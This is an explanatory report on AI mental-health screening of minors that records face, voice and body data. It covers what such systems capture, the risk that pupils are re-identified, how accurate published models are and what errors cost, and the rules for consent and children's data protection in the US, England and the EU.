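# Consent, data protection and re-identification when AI screening collects face, body and voice data from minors

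## What AI screening records from an adolescent

AI screening for mental health uses a machine-learning model to flag people who may have a condition such as depression or anxiety, so that a clinician can assess them. The flag is not a diagnosis. Several research groups have built such systems for adolescents, roughly ages 10 to 17, and they often work in schools, where a small team can reach thousands of pupils. The established screening tool is a questionnaire. Newer systems add video of the face, audio of the voice, body signals such as the pulse, and a transcript of what the young person said. Each type of data is called a modality, and a multimodal dataset holds several modalities for each person.

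*AdoDAS* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset and gives the usual reasons for wanting more than a questionnaire. Questionnaires depend on self-report, specialists are scarce, and symptoms are hard to observe consistently across settings.

Recordings raise problems that a tick-box questionnaire does not, because a face or voice can identify someone even after researchers remove the name. A minor (anyone under the legal age of majority, usually 18) often cannot consent to the recording alone, so someone else must consent on their behalf. Data protection law limits what a school, university or company may do with the files, and their safety depends partly on how easily an outsider could match them to names again.

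### One session with the robot

A research group at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, China, installed an Android application in a portable robot and used it to screen 3,783 middle-school pupils. The group first described the project in a September 2023 preprint, *GAME* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which is named after its model. In March 2025 the group posted a revised version under a new title, *Interactive robot with multimodal multitask model for early screening* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and its abstract gives the same number of pupils and the same results. The work does not seem to have been published in a journal. The lead author's web page, Du's *Biography*, lists journal articles up to 2025 but has both versions under preprints.

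A school screening needs a way to match each recording to a pupil. Suppose the session starts with a form where the pupil enters their sex, age, class number and student ID. Anyone at the school with access to the pupil register can identify the pupil from the student ID, and even an outsider can use the other three entries to greatly reduce the number of pupils it could be.

In this kind of research, the model usually learns to predict questionnaire results from the recordings. Luo and colleagues, for instance, used 21 questions about depression, anxiety and stress. To train the model, a team has to store each pupil's answers with the recordings of their face and voice, and those answers are probably the most sensitive data in the file.

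The robot's application combines mini-games with a recorded chat. Du and colleagues collected facial images, physiological signs, voice recordings and transcripts from the sessions. How much a pupil reveals in the chat depends on the prompts. In an earlier study that *Robotising Psychometrics* (2024) draws on, a small humanoid robot called Nao asked children aged 8 to 13 to recall a recent happy memory and a sad one, then read out 13 statements about their mood over the past two weeks. The session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. A sad memory can easily involve a named friend, a parent's illness or a fight at school, in which case the recording also holds information about people who took no part in the session.

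A team may also record more pupils than it analyses. A file too incomplete to train a model on may still contain a student ID and a minute of clear video, so the number of pupils in a paper's results may understate how many pupils' data somebody holds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also combine video with game elements to screen adolescents for depression in *Gamified video-based affective computing framework for adolescent depression screening*. A trial in the ISRCTN clinical study registry, *Pediatric RObot-aided versus Moderator-led Interview Screening (PROMIS)*, compares three ways of detecting signs of mental illness in people aged 10 to 19, including robot-aided and human-led interviews. The range of signals is also growing, as Du and several colleagues who worked on the GAME papers have a published patent document for a device that detects depression from electrical activity in the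 brain.

### From the recording to numbers

Before a model can use a video file, software reduces it to numbers called derived features. These are measurements computed from a recording, and they may be kept or shared in its place.

A common first step in analysing the face is to compute landmarks, which are points that the software places on features such as the brows, eyelids, nose, lips and jaw and follows through the video. If it tracks 400 points with three coordinates each at 30 pictures a second, one second of video yields 400 × 3 × 30 = 36,000 numbers. An expression model works mainly from how the points move as the student smiles, frowns or presses their lips together. The coordinates also contain measurements that barely change because they depend on bone, such as the distance between the eye sockets or the length of the nose. A face-matching program could in principle use those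 measurements. Both kinds of information are mixed together in the same coordinates, so they can't be separated simply by deleting a column.

Software can also record the position of the eyes, from which a researcher can estimate where the pupil was looking and how steadily.

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) can estimate the adolescent's pulse from the same ordinary video, using changes in skin colour that a human viewer would not notice. Blood absorbs light, especially green light. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the small vessels under the skin, so the skin briefly reflects slightly less green light, and the camera registers the difference. In a single pixel, that difference is often smaller than one step on the 256-step scale that cameras commonly use for each colour, and the camera's own noise obscures it.

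Averaging brings it back. The software finds the face, selects a patch of skin on the forehead or cheeks, and takes the mean green value over the whole patch in every frame:

G(t) = (g₁(t) + g₂(t) + … + g_N(t)) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the green values of the N pixels in the patch at time t. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging reduces it by a factor of √N, so averaging 10,000 pixels makes it a hundred times smaller. The pulse remains because it shifts all the pixels in the same direction at once. A filter then removes frequencies outside the plausible range for a heart, about 0.7 to 3 cycles a second, and the software finds the strongest remaining frequency, f. The pulse in beats per minute is 60 × f, so a peak at 1.3 cycles a second means 78 beats per minute. Breathing appears as a slower rhythm of a few tenths of a cycle a second, either in the averaged signal before filtering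 or in small movements of the head and shoulders.

Longer clips give finer estimates of pulse and breathing rates. With T seconds of video, this simple method can distinguish frequencies about 1/T cycles per second apart, or roughly six beats a minute for a ten-second clip. Movement, talking and poor light all disturb the signal, and a 13-year-old who is playing a game and answering questions is likely to move and talk a lot. Pulse and breathing figures from such a video are therefore estimates, probably rougher than readings from a finger sensor.

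Researchers have also tried to extract more than a pulse rate from facial video. The review *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception* covers work in which neural networks analyse the pulse wave in such video to help predict blood pressure. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) needs no special camera or new recording session. Heavy compression can destroy the signal, but anyone who holds a video of good enough quality can run the analysis years later, even if the video was filmed for another purpose.

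The voice goes through a different process. A neural network takes in a stretch of sound and puts out an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that summarises the clip. No single number in the list means anything that a person could name. What carries the information is the distance between lists. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v,

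cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If the developers trained the network to tell speakers apart, two clips of the same pupil will score high even when the words differ. If they trained it for something else, such as recognising words or emotions, the embedding may still hold a good deal about the speaker, because a voice's pitch and timbre affect every sound that the network has to interpret. "We stored embeddings, not audio" can therefore describe very different levels of protection, depending on the network.

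The transcript records the pupil's words but not the sound of their voice. It includes any names and places the pupil mentioned unless someone removes them.

GAME then merges the modalities. It uses an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the inputs most useful for a given prediction, and EmbraceNet, a network design for combining several kinds of data. Du and colleagues report accuracies between 73.34% and 92.77%, and found that the contribution of each modality varied with the condition. To do this, they had to match each person's face, voice, body signals and transcript. Most multimodal models learn from records linked in this way, so the linking happens at the start of the project, before anyone considers sharing the data.

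A single face video shows who the pupil is, what expressions they made, and roughly how fast their heart was beating. A school can leave a question it should not ask off a paper questionnaire, but it cannot record a pupil's face on video and leave out one of these kinds of information. It can only choose what to compute from the video and what to do with the video afterwards.

### The basic terms, applied to the session

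Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. In this everyday sense, the pupil's face video is biometric data, and so are the landmarks and the voice embedding if they retain enough detail to identify the pupil. Legal definitions vary by jurisdiction, and some exclude data that an engineer would include.

The session also produces health-adjacent data, which is data collected outside medical care that can be used to infer a health condition. The pupil in a school session is not a patient, and no doctor need be present, but the file may contain a pulse estimate, the pupil's answers about their state of mind and, once the model has run, a prediction that the pupil may be depressed. Medical confidentiality rules would cover the same facts in a hospital record but may not cover them in a school project, and even the team may be unsure which rules apply.

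A direct identifier points to one person on its own. The student ID does this for anyone with access to the register. If the team replaces it with a code, such as P0417, and keeps the list that connects codes to pupils (the key) in a locked file, the data are pseudonymised. Whoever holds the key can still restore the identities, but a thief who steals only the coded data does not get a list of names, which is an improvement. A student ID that stays in the file is also a weak pseudonym, and the school holds the key.

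Anonymised data must meet a much harder test, which is that nobody can still identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Destroying the key is not enough if the file still contains a recognisable face. Authors often use the word more loosely. Luo and colleagues, for example, describe the features and transcripts they distribute as anonymised, but warn that withholding the raw recordings "does not establish anonymity or formal privacy". These statements are consistent if "anonymised" means that they removed the obvious identifiers, and the warning means that they have not shown that nobody could identify the participants.

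Sex, age and class number are quasi-identifiers, details that identify someone only in combination with others. If the 3,783 pupils in GAME spanned four years of age, sex and age would divide them into eight groups averaging about 473 pupils, so a stranger who knew only those two facts would be unlikely to find the right record. Class number narrows the search much further, because the 6,000 participants in the AdoDAS dataset came from 250 classes, an average of 24 from each. If 12 of the 24 participants from a class are girls, split evenly between two ages, someone who knows a girl's age and class is left with six possible records.

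The average also understates the risk to the most identifiable pupils. Pupils in one class are nearly all within a year of each other in age, so a boy who has repeated a year may be the only 15-year-old boy in the room. The three details would then identify him as well as his name would, at least to anyone who knows the class and which school the code stands for. If the known details match k people in a file, a guess among them is right with probability 1/k. Researchers judging the risk therefore need to look at the smallest groups as well as the average.

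Re-identification means connecting a record to a real person after the name has been removed. It can happen in several ways with a session like this one. A teacher who has access to the file could look up the student ID. A classmate could read a transcript and recognise the story about the broken arm at the swimming gala. A stranger could take a voice embedding, compute another from a video the pupil has posted online, and find that the two are close. The teacher and the classmate need no technical skill, but they do need access, which depends on how the team stores and shares the data.

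Linkage is the matching of records that belong to the same person, across datasets or modalities. If a researcher works out that record P0417 from this year's screening and record Q1120 from another project belong to the same pupil, the researcher learns more about the pupil, but the match does not by itself reveal a name. If either record is later connected to a name, the other is identified too. The GAME dataset links face, voice, body signals and transcript from the start, so a person who recognises the voice could also learn what is in the rest of the record.

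### Permission and release

Before researchers record a minor, ethics committees commonly expect them to get permission from a parent or guardian and, separately, the minor's own agreement to take part, called assent.

University approval does not establish that parents gave permission or that pupils agreed, because an ethics committee can approve a study with full permission, a simplified procedure or none, under its own rules. An outsider needs the team's own description to learn what it told the parents, or whether a pupil could refuse the camera and stay in class. Researchers often put these details in a supplementary file or the ethics application, and it is usually the journal that requires a printed consent statement.

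Luo and colleagues report that in the AdoDAS project, legal guardians gave written consent and students gave assent. *Robotising Psychometrics* used data from only 36 of the original robot study's 41 participants, because only those children's parents or guardians had consented to sharing the data with a researcher who had newly joined the team. Parents could decide who saw the data separately from whether their child took part, and respecting their decisions reduced the sample by five children, about 12%. If taking part had required agreeing to unlimited sharing, the researchers would not have learned that some families accepted one but not the other.

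A team can share derived features and transcripts instead of the recordings, as Luo and colleagues did. Someone who downloads landmarks and embeddings cannot watch the video and recognise a child they know, which removes the most obvious danger. The remaining risk depends on which features the team releases, in how much detail and alongside what other data. The term "derived features" can refer to a table of each pupil's average pulse and average pitch, which reveals little about anyone's identity. It can also refer to the full track of the facial landmarks through a session, which, together with a speaker embedding, sex, age and class number, would keep much of what made the original video identifying.

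### Why it matters that the subjects are minors

Adults who volunteer to be recorded make their own decision about their face and voice, but other people make most of the decisions for a pupil in a school screening programme. Researchers choose the sensors, an ethics committee approves the protocol, a headteacher allows the robot into the building, and a parent may sign a form. These people usually mean well, but their interests differ from the pupil's. A parent may want to see a result that a 15-year-old would prefer to keep private. The school may welcome a list of pupils at risk, while the pupil worries about what a teacher will think of them if their name is on it.

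A recording made at 12 has more years in which to leak, change hands or be identified by better matching software than one made in adulthood. A low mood at 12 may also reveal very little about the adult who later applies for a job or for insurance. A child can't change their face after a leak as they could a password, although faces and voices alter with growth, so an early recording may become less identifying. In many countries, a pupil screened by a robot at 12 gains the full right to decide about the data at 18, but can use that right only if they remember the session and can find out who still has the file.

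## How accurate the screening is and what errors cost

A school that records pupils' faces and voices takes on the risk of holding that data, usually on the grounds that the recordings help it find pupils who need care. Most papers lead with accuracy, the share of participants the model classified correctly. Reported accuracies for GAME, the model used in the Shenzhen school robot, range from about 73% to 93%. Accuracy alone does not show how many unwell pupils a model missed or how many healthy ones it flagged.

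Accuracy can also be high simply because most pupils are well. If 80% of a school's pupils are well, a program that flags nobody is right 80% of the time.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of pupils with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of pupils without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged pupils who really have the condition, so it matters most to a pupil who has just received a flag. It depends on the test and also on prevalence, the proportion of pupils who have the condition:

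PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. At a prevalence of 20%, 200 pupils have the condition, and the test catches 160 of them and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 160 of the 800 who don't have it, so a flag is right half the time. At a prevalence of 5%, 50 pupils have the condition. The test catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950, so a flag is right about 17% of the time.

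The test's accuracy is 80% in both cases. At 5% prevalence, a program that flagged nobody would score 95%.

Both prevalences are realistic. *Faces of the Mind* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 8,281 pupils aged 10 to 18 in Jiangsu, China, who had answered a 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. About 24% scored above the normal range for depression, and about 5% scored as severe or extremely severe. False alarms will therefore most outnumber true ones when a school screens for severe depression, the cases it most wants to find.

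### Results from clinics and from schools

Some of the highest accuracy figures come from studies that recruited many patients. In *Bridging the gap between subjective and objective measures*, Zeng, Yang and Kuang (2026) recruited 771 adolescents aged 12 to 18 through a hospital outpatient department and secondary schools in Chongqing, China. The participants watched short humorous videos in front of a camera, read passages aloud and filled in a 20-item depression questionnaire. Two psychiatrists then interviewed each participant to make a diagnosis, and a third resolved disagreements. The psychiatrists diagnosed depression in 543 participants (70%).

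The best model reached 95.05% accuracy with face, voice and questionnaire data, and 92.70% with face and voice only, so adding the questionnaire raised accuracy by 2.35 percentage points. To decide whether to record anyone, a school would need to know how much face and voice data add to the questionnaire. Zeng and colleagues did not report a model that used the questionnaire alone, so a school can't work this out from their results.

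Because 70% of the participants were depressed, a program that flagged everyone would have been right 70% of the time. Given only face and voice data, the neural network that Zeng and colleagues tested came close to flagging everyone. It caught every depressed participant but was 71% accurate overall.

In *A virtual reality-based multimodal framework for adolescent depression screening using machine learning*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity, eye movements and heart rhythm in 51 adolescents with a first episode of depression and 64 healthy ones during a ten-minute virtual-reality session. Their machine-learning model was 81.7% accurate but identified only 65% of the depressed group, or about 33 of the 51. The depressed group was also about two years older on average (16.3 against 14.1 years). Brain and heart signals change with age, so the model may partly have been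 detecting age.

The table applies these results to 1,000 pupils at 5% prevalence. Its specificities (about 90% and 85% for the two models from Chongqing, and 95% for the virtual-reality model) are derived from other figures the two teams published.

| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative test, 80% sensitivity and specificity | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |
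| Zeng and colleagues, face and voice | 48 | about 145 | 2 | 25% |
| Zeng and colleagues, face, voice and questionnaire | 49 | about 95 | 1 | 34% |
| Wu and colleagues, body signals | 32 | about 45 | 18 | 42% |

Even a model with 95% accuracy in its own study would be wrong about two out of three pupils it flagged. Its results in a school would probably be worse, because a study that compares patients with healthy volunteers leaves out many of the pupils who are hardest to classify, including the many who are tired, grieving or anxious but not depressed.

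The same caution applies to the study by Li and colleagues, who extracted facial muscle movements, gaze, head position and estimates of emotional tone from short videos recorded during a game. They report that their model separated depressed adolescents from healthy controls with "strong external generalization", meaning that it also worked on data from outside the training sample. That is a better test than repeated trials on one sample, but it still compares depressed adolescents with healthy ones.

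Xu and colleagues tested face-only models on a much larger group of ordinary pupils, and the models did little better than guessing. The team recruited 11,427 pupils and filmed them on a tablet as they read a neutral story aloud. After quality checks, it had complete data for 8,281. The team used software to compute 8,508 features from each video and several models to predict whether a pupil's questionnaire score was normal. Accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and the area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.52 to 0.60. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen affected pupil higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

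One of the better results was for stress, with a sensitivity of 53% and, if the test groups were of equal size, a specificity of roughly 60%. Among 1,000 pupils of whom 200 were affected, that model would flag about 106 correctly and 320 wrongly. About a quarter of the flagged pupils would be affected, compared with a fifth of pupils picked at random.

When the researchers left out pupils with mild scores, accuracy rose to about 65% at best, which again suggests that these pupils are harder to classify. A real screening programme can't leave them out.

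Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a small sample and then fails on new people. Published models that had done well on datasets of a few hundred people did much worse on the Xu dataset. The researchers also point out that questionnaire scores are subjective, so the label of a pupil near the cut-off is partly arbitrary. The results may also differ because their models had no voice data and because a short neutral reading may prompt few facial signs of distress.

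These results are harder to reconcile with GAME, which also involved thousands of school pupils. GAME used voice, body signals and a transcript as well as the face. A transcript of a chat about feelings can contain much of the information a questionnaire collects, so the transcript may account for some of the difference. If it does, a school could get much of the benefit without filming anyone.

### Whether a school needs the recording

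Xu and colleagues trained their models to predict answers that pupils had already given on a questionnaire, and Luo and colleagues set a similar task with their AdoDAS dataset. If accuracy is measured against those answers, a model can at best match the questionnaire. A school that already has the answers gains nothing from less accurate predictions of them, and it would have to record minors' faces to make those predictions.

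Supporters of recording reply that adolescents under-report their symptoms, often because of stigma, and that a face or voice may show what they leave out. They also argue that a questionnaire loses value with repetition. Pupils who fill in the same form every term may stop reading it, or learn which answers lead to a meeting with the counsellor. Once developers have trained a model, a school could in principle run it without asking the questions again.

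But under-reporting also affects the training data. If a pupil hides her symptoms on the questionnaire, the developers label her as healthy, which trains the model to classify faces like hers as healthy. The model may still flag her if she looks and sounds like pupils who admitted their symptoms, but the evaluation will then count a correct flag as an error. Only an independent check, such as a clinical interview, can distinguish these correct flags from real false positives, and even an interview depends partly on what the pupil is willing to say.

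Some pupils also under-report by choice. A 14-year-old who skips a question about hopelessness may be ill and frightened, or may not want the school to know. Pupils can choose what to disclose on a questionnaire, but not when a model infers the answer from their faces. Many people would accept losing that choice if it prevented a suicide, but it is much harder to justify for a mild low mood.

The best evidence in favour of recording comes from a study that predicted a later diagnosis instead of a questionnaire score. *Digital assessment of nonverbal behaviors forecasts first onset of depression* (Ozturk, Feltman and colleagues, 2024) followed 359 girls aged 13 to 15 from Suffolk County, New York, who had never had depression. The researchers filmed each girl during a clinical interview and used commercial software to measure her head movement and 20 facial muscle movements. Over the next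 three years, 70 of the girls (19.5%) developed a depressive disorder.

Face and head movement alone forecast these cases with an AUC of 0.70. The girls who later became depressed had moved their heads, lowered their brows and dropped their jaws more than the other girls. In this sample, all three movements still helped the forecast after the researchers added the girls' reports of depressive symptoms and rumination (dwelling on bad feelings), and the combined AUC was 0.78.

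The gain is modest, however. To catch 90% of the future cases, the combined model had to flag 65% of the girls, or about 233. Of those flags, 63 would be right, and the model would miss seven girls who later became depressed. Ozturk and colleagues suggest using such a setting to rule out girls at very low risk, and conclude that the effects of face and head movement are too small to use on their own. They also seem to have built and tested the model on the same 359 girls, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it would be on other girls.

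Another explanation the researchers offer for the head movement is that girls with more troubles had more upsetting things to talk about in the interview. If so, the camera may have indirectly picked up what the girls were already telling the interviewer.

A fairly simple study could settle much of this. Researchers would invite every pupil in a set of ordinary schools to complete the questionnaire and the recording session, then have clinicians who had seen neither set of results interview them. If that cost too much, the clinicians could interview a random sample, as long as it included pupils with low scores. The researchers would then compare the questionnaire alone, the recording alone and both together, with each method flagging the same number of pupils, in schools that had supplied no training data. If adding the recording found ten more depressed pupils per 1,000, a school could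 weigh that benefit against the risk of holding the data. A second round a year later would show whether the questionnaire had become less useful and whether the recording was still as useful as before.

The comparison should also include a questionnaire with a lower cut-off. That would catch more of the pupils who play down their symptoms without needing a camera, but it would also produce more false alarms. Zeng and colleagues could run a first version of this comparison with the questionnaire scores and psychiatrists' diagnoses they already have for all 771 participants.

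### Unequal errors

An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. In the Chongqing sample, 417 of the 543 depressed participants were girls. A model that caught 99% of the depressed girls and 90% of the depressed boys would have an overall sensitivity of 97%, about what Zeng and colleagues report, yet it would miss depressed boys at ten times the rate of depressed girls. Voices and faces usually reveal sex, so a model trained on such a sample could learn to treat being a girl as a sign of depression. Zeng and colleagues give no error rates by sex, so it is unknown whether their model did this. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) examines this problem with data from the United States and China.

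There is even less evidence on ethnicity. The girls in the forecasting study were 90% white. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial face analysis had error rates of up to 34% for women with darker skin. They know of no similar finding for software that reads facial expressions, and note that the program they used was trained on many African and Asian faces. They warn that there may still be undetected bias.

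Age may also affect accuracy. Earlier studies mostly found that depressed adults move their heads less, but the girls who later became depressed moved theirs more. A model trained on depressed adults might therefore count an at-risk 14-year-old's head movement as a sign of lower risk.

### After the flag

Research on the harms of school screening mostly concerns questionnaires. In *Potential mental health-related harms associated with the universal screening*, Braund, Baker and colleagues (2024) list the harms that earlier work has warned of. A pupil whom screening misses may go without help, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment, shame, isolation and stigma. The questions may also upset some pupils. In one survey they cite, one parent in ten saw possible harms, including a lack of trained staff and discomfort or stigma for the pupil.

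Their own analysis of 1,802 pupils in 22 secondary schools in New South Wales, Australia, is more reassuring. The researchers had randomly assigned each school to one of two screening procedures. In the intensive one, pupils answered questions about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts and received help matched to their answers. Those with the most serious symptoms saw a school counsellor within 48 hours. The other pupils answered a shorter set of questions and got general advice on where to find help. After 12 weeks, the intensive group was no worse off on the harms measured, and its pupils were less likely to say they had needed support but not asked anyone for it. The trial had no unscreened group, so it cannot show whether screening itself does harm. Findings on stigma are mixed, according to *The impact of universal mental health screening on stigma in primary schools*.

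In the intensive procedure, counsellors could also log in to a secure platform to see which pupils the screening had identified, and a report of suicidal thoughts triggered the school's mandatory reporting procedures. A pupil who ticks a box about suicide can at least guess that an adult may respond, but a pupil flagged by AI may not know what in their face or voice caused the flag, and will find it hard to dispute in front of a parent or teacher. A false alarm may stay in the school's records, or in a parent's mind, even after a clinician has found nothing wrong.

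False alarms also take up counsellors' time. In the example with 5% prevalence, the screening flags 230 pupils. At half an hour each, a counsellor needs 115 hours, or about three working weeks, and spends 95 of those hours with pupils who do not have the condition. If a school cannot provide those hours, some pupils will be left with a worrying result and no appointment.

Questionnaires can lead pupils to care when a school does follow up. *A qualitative analysis of participant experiences with universal school-based depression screening* describes SHIELD, a trial involving 12,909 adolescents in 14 Pennsylvania high schools. The trial compared giving everyone a depression questionnaire with the usual practice of referring pupils whose behaviour worried staff. Braund and colleagues report that the trial found pupils in the questionnaire group 5.9 times as likely to be identified and 2.1 times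 as likely to start treatment. The main reason pupils in the trial did not start treatment was that they or a parent had not consented. A camera system would have to improve on those results to justify the extra data it collects.

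## Who has the right to consent for a minor

Someone must consent before AI screening starts recording a minor, not only before treatment. Who can consent depends largely on who runs the session. A 15-year-old may be able to consent alone at a clinic or in an app, but need a parent's signature for the same recording at school or in a university study.

### Research

Under US federal rules, a child can't give informed consent to join a study, so researchers generally need a parent's permission and the child's assent. *§ 46.402 Definitions* in the eCFR defines assent as "a child's affirmative agreement to participate in research". Failing to object does not count, so a pupil who sits down in front of a robot only because the rest of the class did has not assented.

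In the US, a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), decides how many parents must agree. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for permission by parents or guardians and for assent by children* (2020), one parent can be enough if the study carries no more than minimal risk or could directly benefit the child. If neither condition is met, both parents must agree, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.

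US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) guidance on research with children describes minimal risk as roughly the risk of daily life or of a routine physical or psychological test. A depression questionnaire would probably qualify. A face video stored with the answers is harder to classify, because an IRB should also consider the harm a leak could do. If the IRB puts the risk above minimal, one parent's permission may be enough when the team reports results to families and arranges care, because the team can argue that the study offers a direct benefit. The team can't argue this for a study that only collects training data, so that study would need both parents' permission, and the IRB could approve it only if the added risk was minor and the expected knowledge vitally important.

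If the IRB requires assent and the child refuses, the refusal overrides the parents' permission. The IRB can dispense with assent if the children are too young or too unwell to be consulted, or if the study offers an important health benefit available only through research. A depression screening study would struggle to meet the second condition, since a pupil can fill in a questionnaire elsewhere. The IRB can also waive assent on the same grounds as an adult's consent.

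Researchers can ask the IRB to waive parental permission too. The general waiver is for minimal-risk studies that could not practicably be done without it, and it must not harm the participants' rights or welfare. A second waiver covers groups for whom a parent's permission is not a reasonable protection, and HHS gives neglected or abused children as an example. The researchers must then protect the children another way, such as by appointing an advocate, and the waiver must not conflict with federal, state or local law. In some school studies, researchers send home a letter and assume permission unless the parent replies. Since the rules define permission as agreement, a study that counts no reply as permission needs a waiver.

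Some survey and interview studies of adults are exempt from these rules, but those of children are not. A study in which a robot asks 12-year-olds about their mood therefore needs IRB review where the rules apply. The rules cover research that HHS conducts or funds, and some institutions apply them more widely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for clinical investigations of products such as medical devices. One of these, *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), deals with waivers for minimal-risk investigations. A company that uses its own money to test an app that is not a medical device may fall outside both sets of rules.

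Parental permission does not carry over into adulthood. According to HHS, once a participant reaches the legal age of consent, researchers must seek that person's own consent to continue, even if they are only analysing data they can readily link to them. A team that records a 15-year-old and keeps the key linking her coded data to her identity usually has three years before it must contact her again to seek consent or ask the IRB for a waiver.

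### Health care

In England, people aged 16 and 17 can consent to medical treatment under the Family Law Reform Act 1969. A younger child can consent if they understand enough about the proposed treatment. This is called Gillick competence, after Victoria Gillick, who challenged official advice that doctors could sometimes prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her in 1985.

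A clinician judges Gillick competence separately for each decision. A 13-year-old may understand a conversation about low mood well enough to agree to it, but not understand what could happen to a face video on a company's server. A clinic that adds AI screening to an ordinary appointment should therefore assess whether the child understands both the care and the recording.

A competent minor in England can consent to care without a parent, but a court can override their refusal. In 1992 the Court of Appeal held that a court could order treatment for a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes.

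Parents in the United States generally consent to care until a child is 18, but state laws contain many exceptions. Some courts have recognised a mature-minor rule, under which a minor who understands a medical decision well enough can make it. The Illinois Supreme Court did so in 1989, in the case of a 17-year-old with leukaemia who refused blood transfusions. State statutes are more useful to an adolescent who wants mental health care, because they usually set an age at which a minor can consent. That age is 12 in California for outpatient counselling, if the professional considers the minor mature enough, and 14 in Oregon for outpatient diagnosis or treatment of a mental disorder. Idaho, by contrast, has required a parent's consent for nearly all care of minors since July 2024.

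Parents may still learn about care that a minor has the right to consent to. California and Oregon expect the professional to involve the parents at some point, unless there is a good reason not to.

These state laws also affect research. Under the federal definition, a child is someone below the legal age of consent for the procedures in the study. If a study involves only care to which a 15-year-old could consent outside research, HHS does not count her as a child, and she can give her own informed consent. AI screening probably does not qualify. Oregon's statute covers diagnosis and treatment by listed professionals, such as doctors and psychologists, which is quite different from a robot recording a pupil's face to train a model.

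The Oregon Public Health Division's *Children Participation in Research* (2026) deals with this uncertainty directly. Oregon law does not say when minors can consent to research, so the division's IRB borrows the ages for care. It may let minors consent alone from 15, or from 14 in research related to mental health care, on four conditions:

- The study could directly benefit the minor.
- Its procedures do not differ substantially in risk or benefit from treatment to which the minor could already consent.
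- Parental consent is against the minor's interests, extremely difficult to get or impossible to get.
- The study meets the other federal requirements for research with children.

### Online services

The main US law on children's data online is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it through a rule. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), as it stood in August 2026, defines a child as anyone under 13. The rule covers commercial websites and apps directed to children, and others whose operators know they are collecting a child's personal information. It generally excludes nonprofit organisations, so it probably would not cover a nonprofit university's own screening app. If a company ran the same app for profit, the rule would apply, because photographs, video and audio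 of a child count as personal information.

The operator must first send the parent a notice. In it, the operator must describe the information it wants to collect, how it will use that information, and which third parties, by name or by type, would receive it and why. The operator must also explain how to consent and that it will collect nothing from the child without that consent. If the child provided the parent's email address and the parent does not reply within a reasonable time, the operator must delete the address.

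Next, the company must check that the person who agrees is really the parent. The method has to be "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology," to establish this. The rule lists nine methods, and the FTC can approve others:

- The parent signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan.
- The parent pays with a card or online payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction.
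- The parent calls a free telephone line with trained staff.
- The parent speaks to trained staff by video.
- The company checks the parent's government ID against a database, then promptly deletes it.
- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer.
- Software compares the parent's photo ID with a new picture of their face, a trained person confirms the match, and the company promptly deletes both images.
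- The parent consents by email, and the company confirms it with a second email, a letter or a call.
- The parent consents by text message, and the company confirms it in a similar way.

The last two methods are open only to a company that does not disclose the child's information. The 2025 amendments added the questions, the face comparison and the text message to the rule's list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*. A parent could now submit an image of their own face in order to decide whether a company may record their child's face.

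None of these methods of verifying parental consent is reliable in every home. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a US privacy think tank, found that verification can fail because a photo of an ID is blurry, and that children often work out how to get round the process. Asking for a credit card or government ID can also shut out parents who have neither.

The third step is a separate choice about sharing. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) amended the rule and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A parent must now be able to agree to the collection and use of a child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. For a disclosure that is not integral, such as giving the data to another company to train its AI, the operator needs a second verifiable consent. Some parents in the robot study behind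 *Robotising Psychometrics* made a similar distinction.

Under the eCFR text, a parent who has consented can still ask to see what the company has collected from the child, stop further use and have the data deleted. The company must ask the parent again if it makes a material change to what it collects or how it uses or shares the data. An exception for voice recordings would rarely help a screening company, because it applies only if the company collects nothing but the audio, uses it solely to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately.

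COPPA's protection ends on a child's thirteenth birthday, so among minors aged 10 to 17 it covers only those aged 10 to 12. COPPA does not require a company to notify a parent or get parental consent before collecting a 13-year-old's face video. An app for a mixed audience may ask users their age and apply these requirements only to those who say they are under 13, so a 12-year-old who enters a false birth year may get past them. The app must ask for age in a neutral way that does not encourage a false answer.

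State laws fill part of the gap. In California, for example, a business cannot sell the data of a 13-, 14- or 15-year-old unless that adolescent opts in. However, this rule does not cover the other things a company can do with a recording, and it does not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a higher age in many countries. Article 8 applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to use the child's data. The default age for consenting alone is 16, but member states can lower it to as low as 13. Belgium chose 13, Austria 14 and France 15, while Germany kept 16. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise consent. In France, both the child and a parent must consent if the child is under 15.

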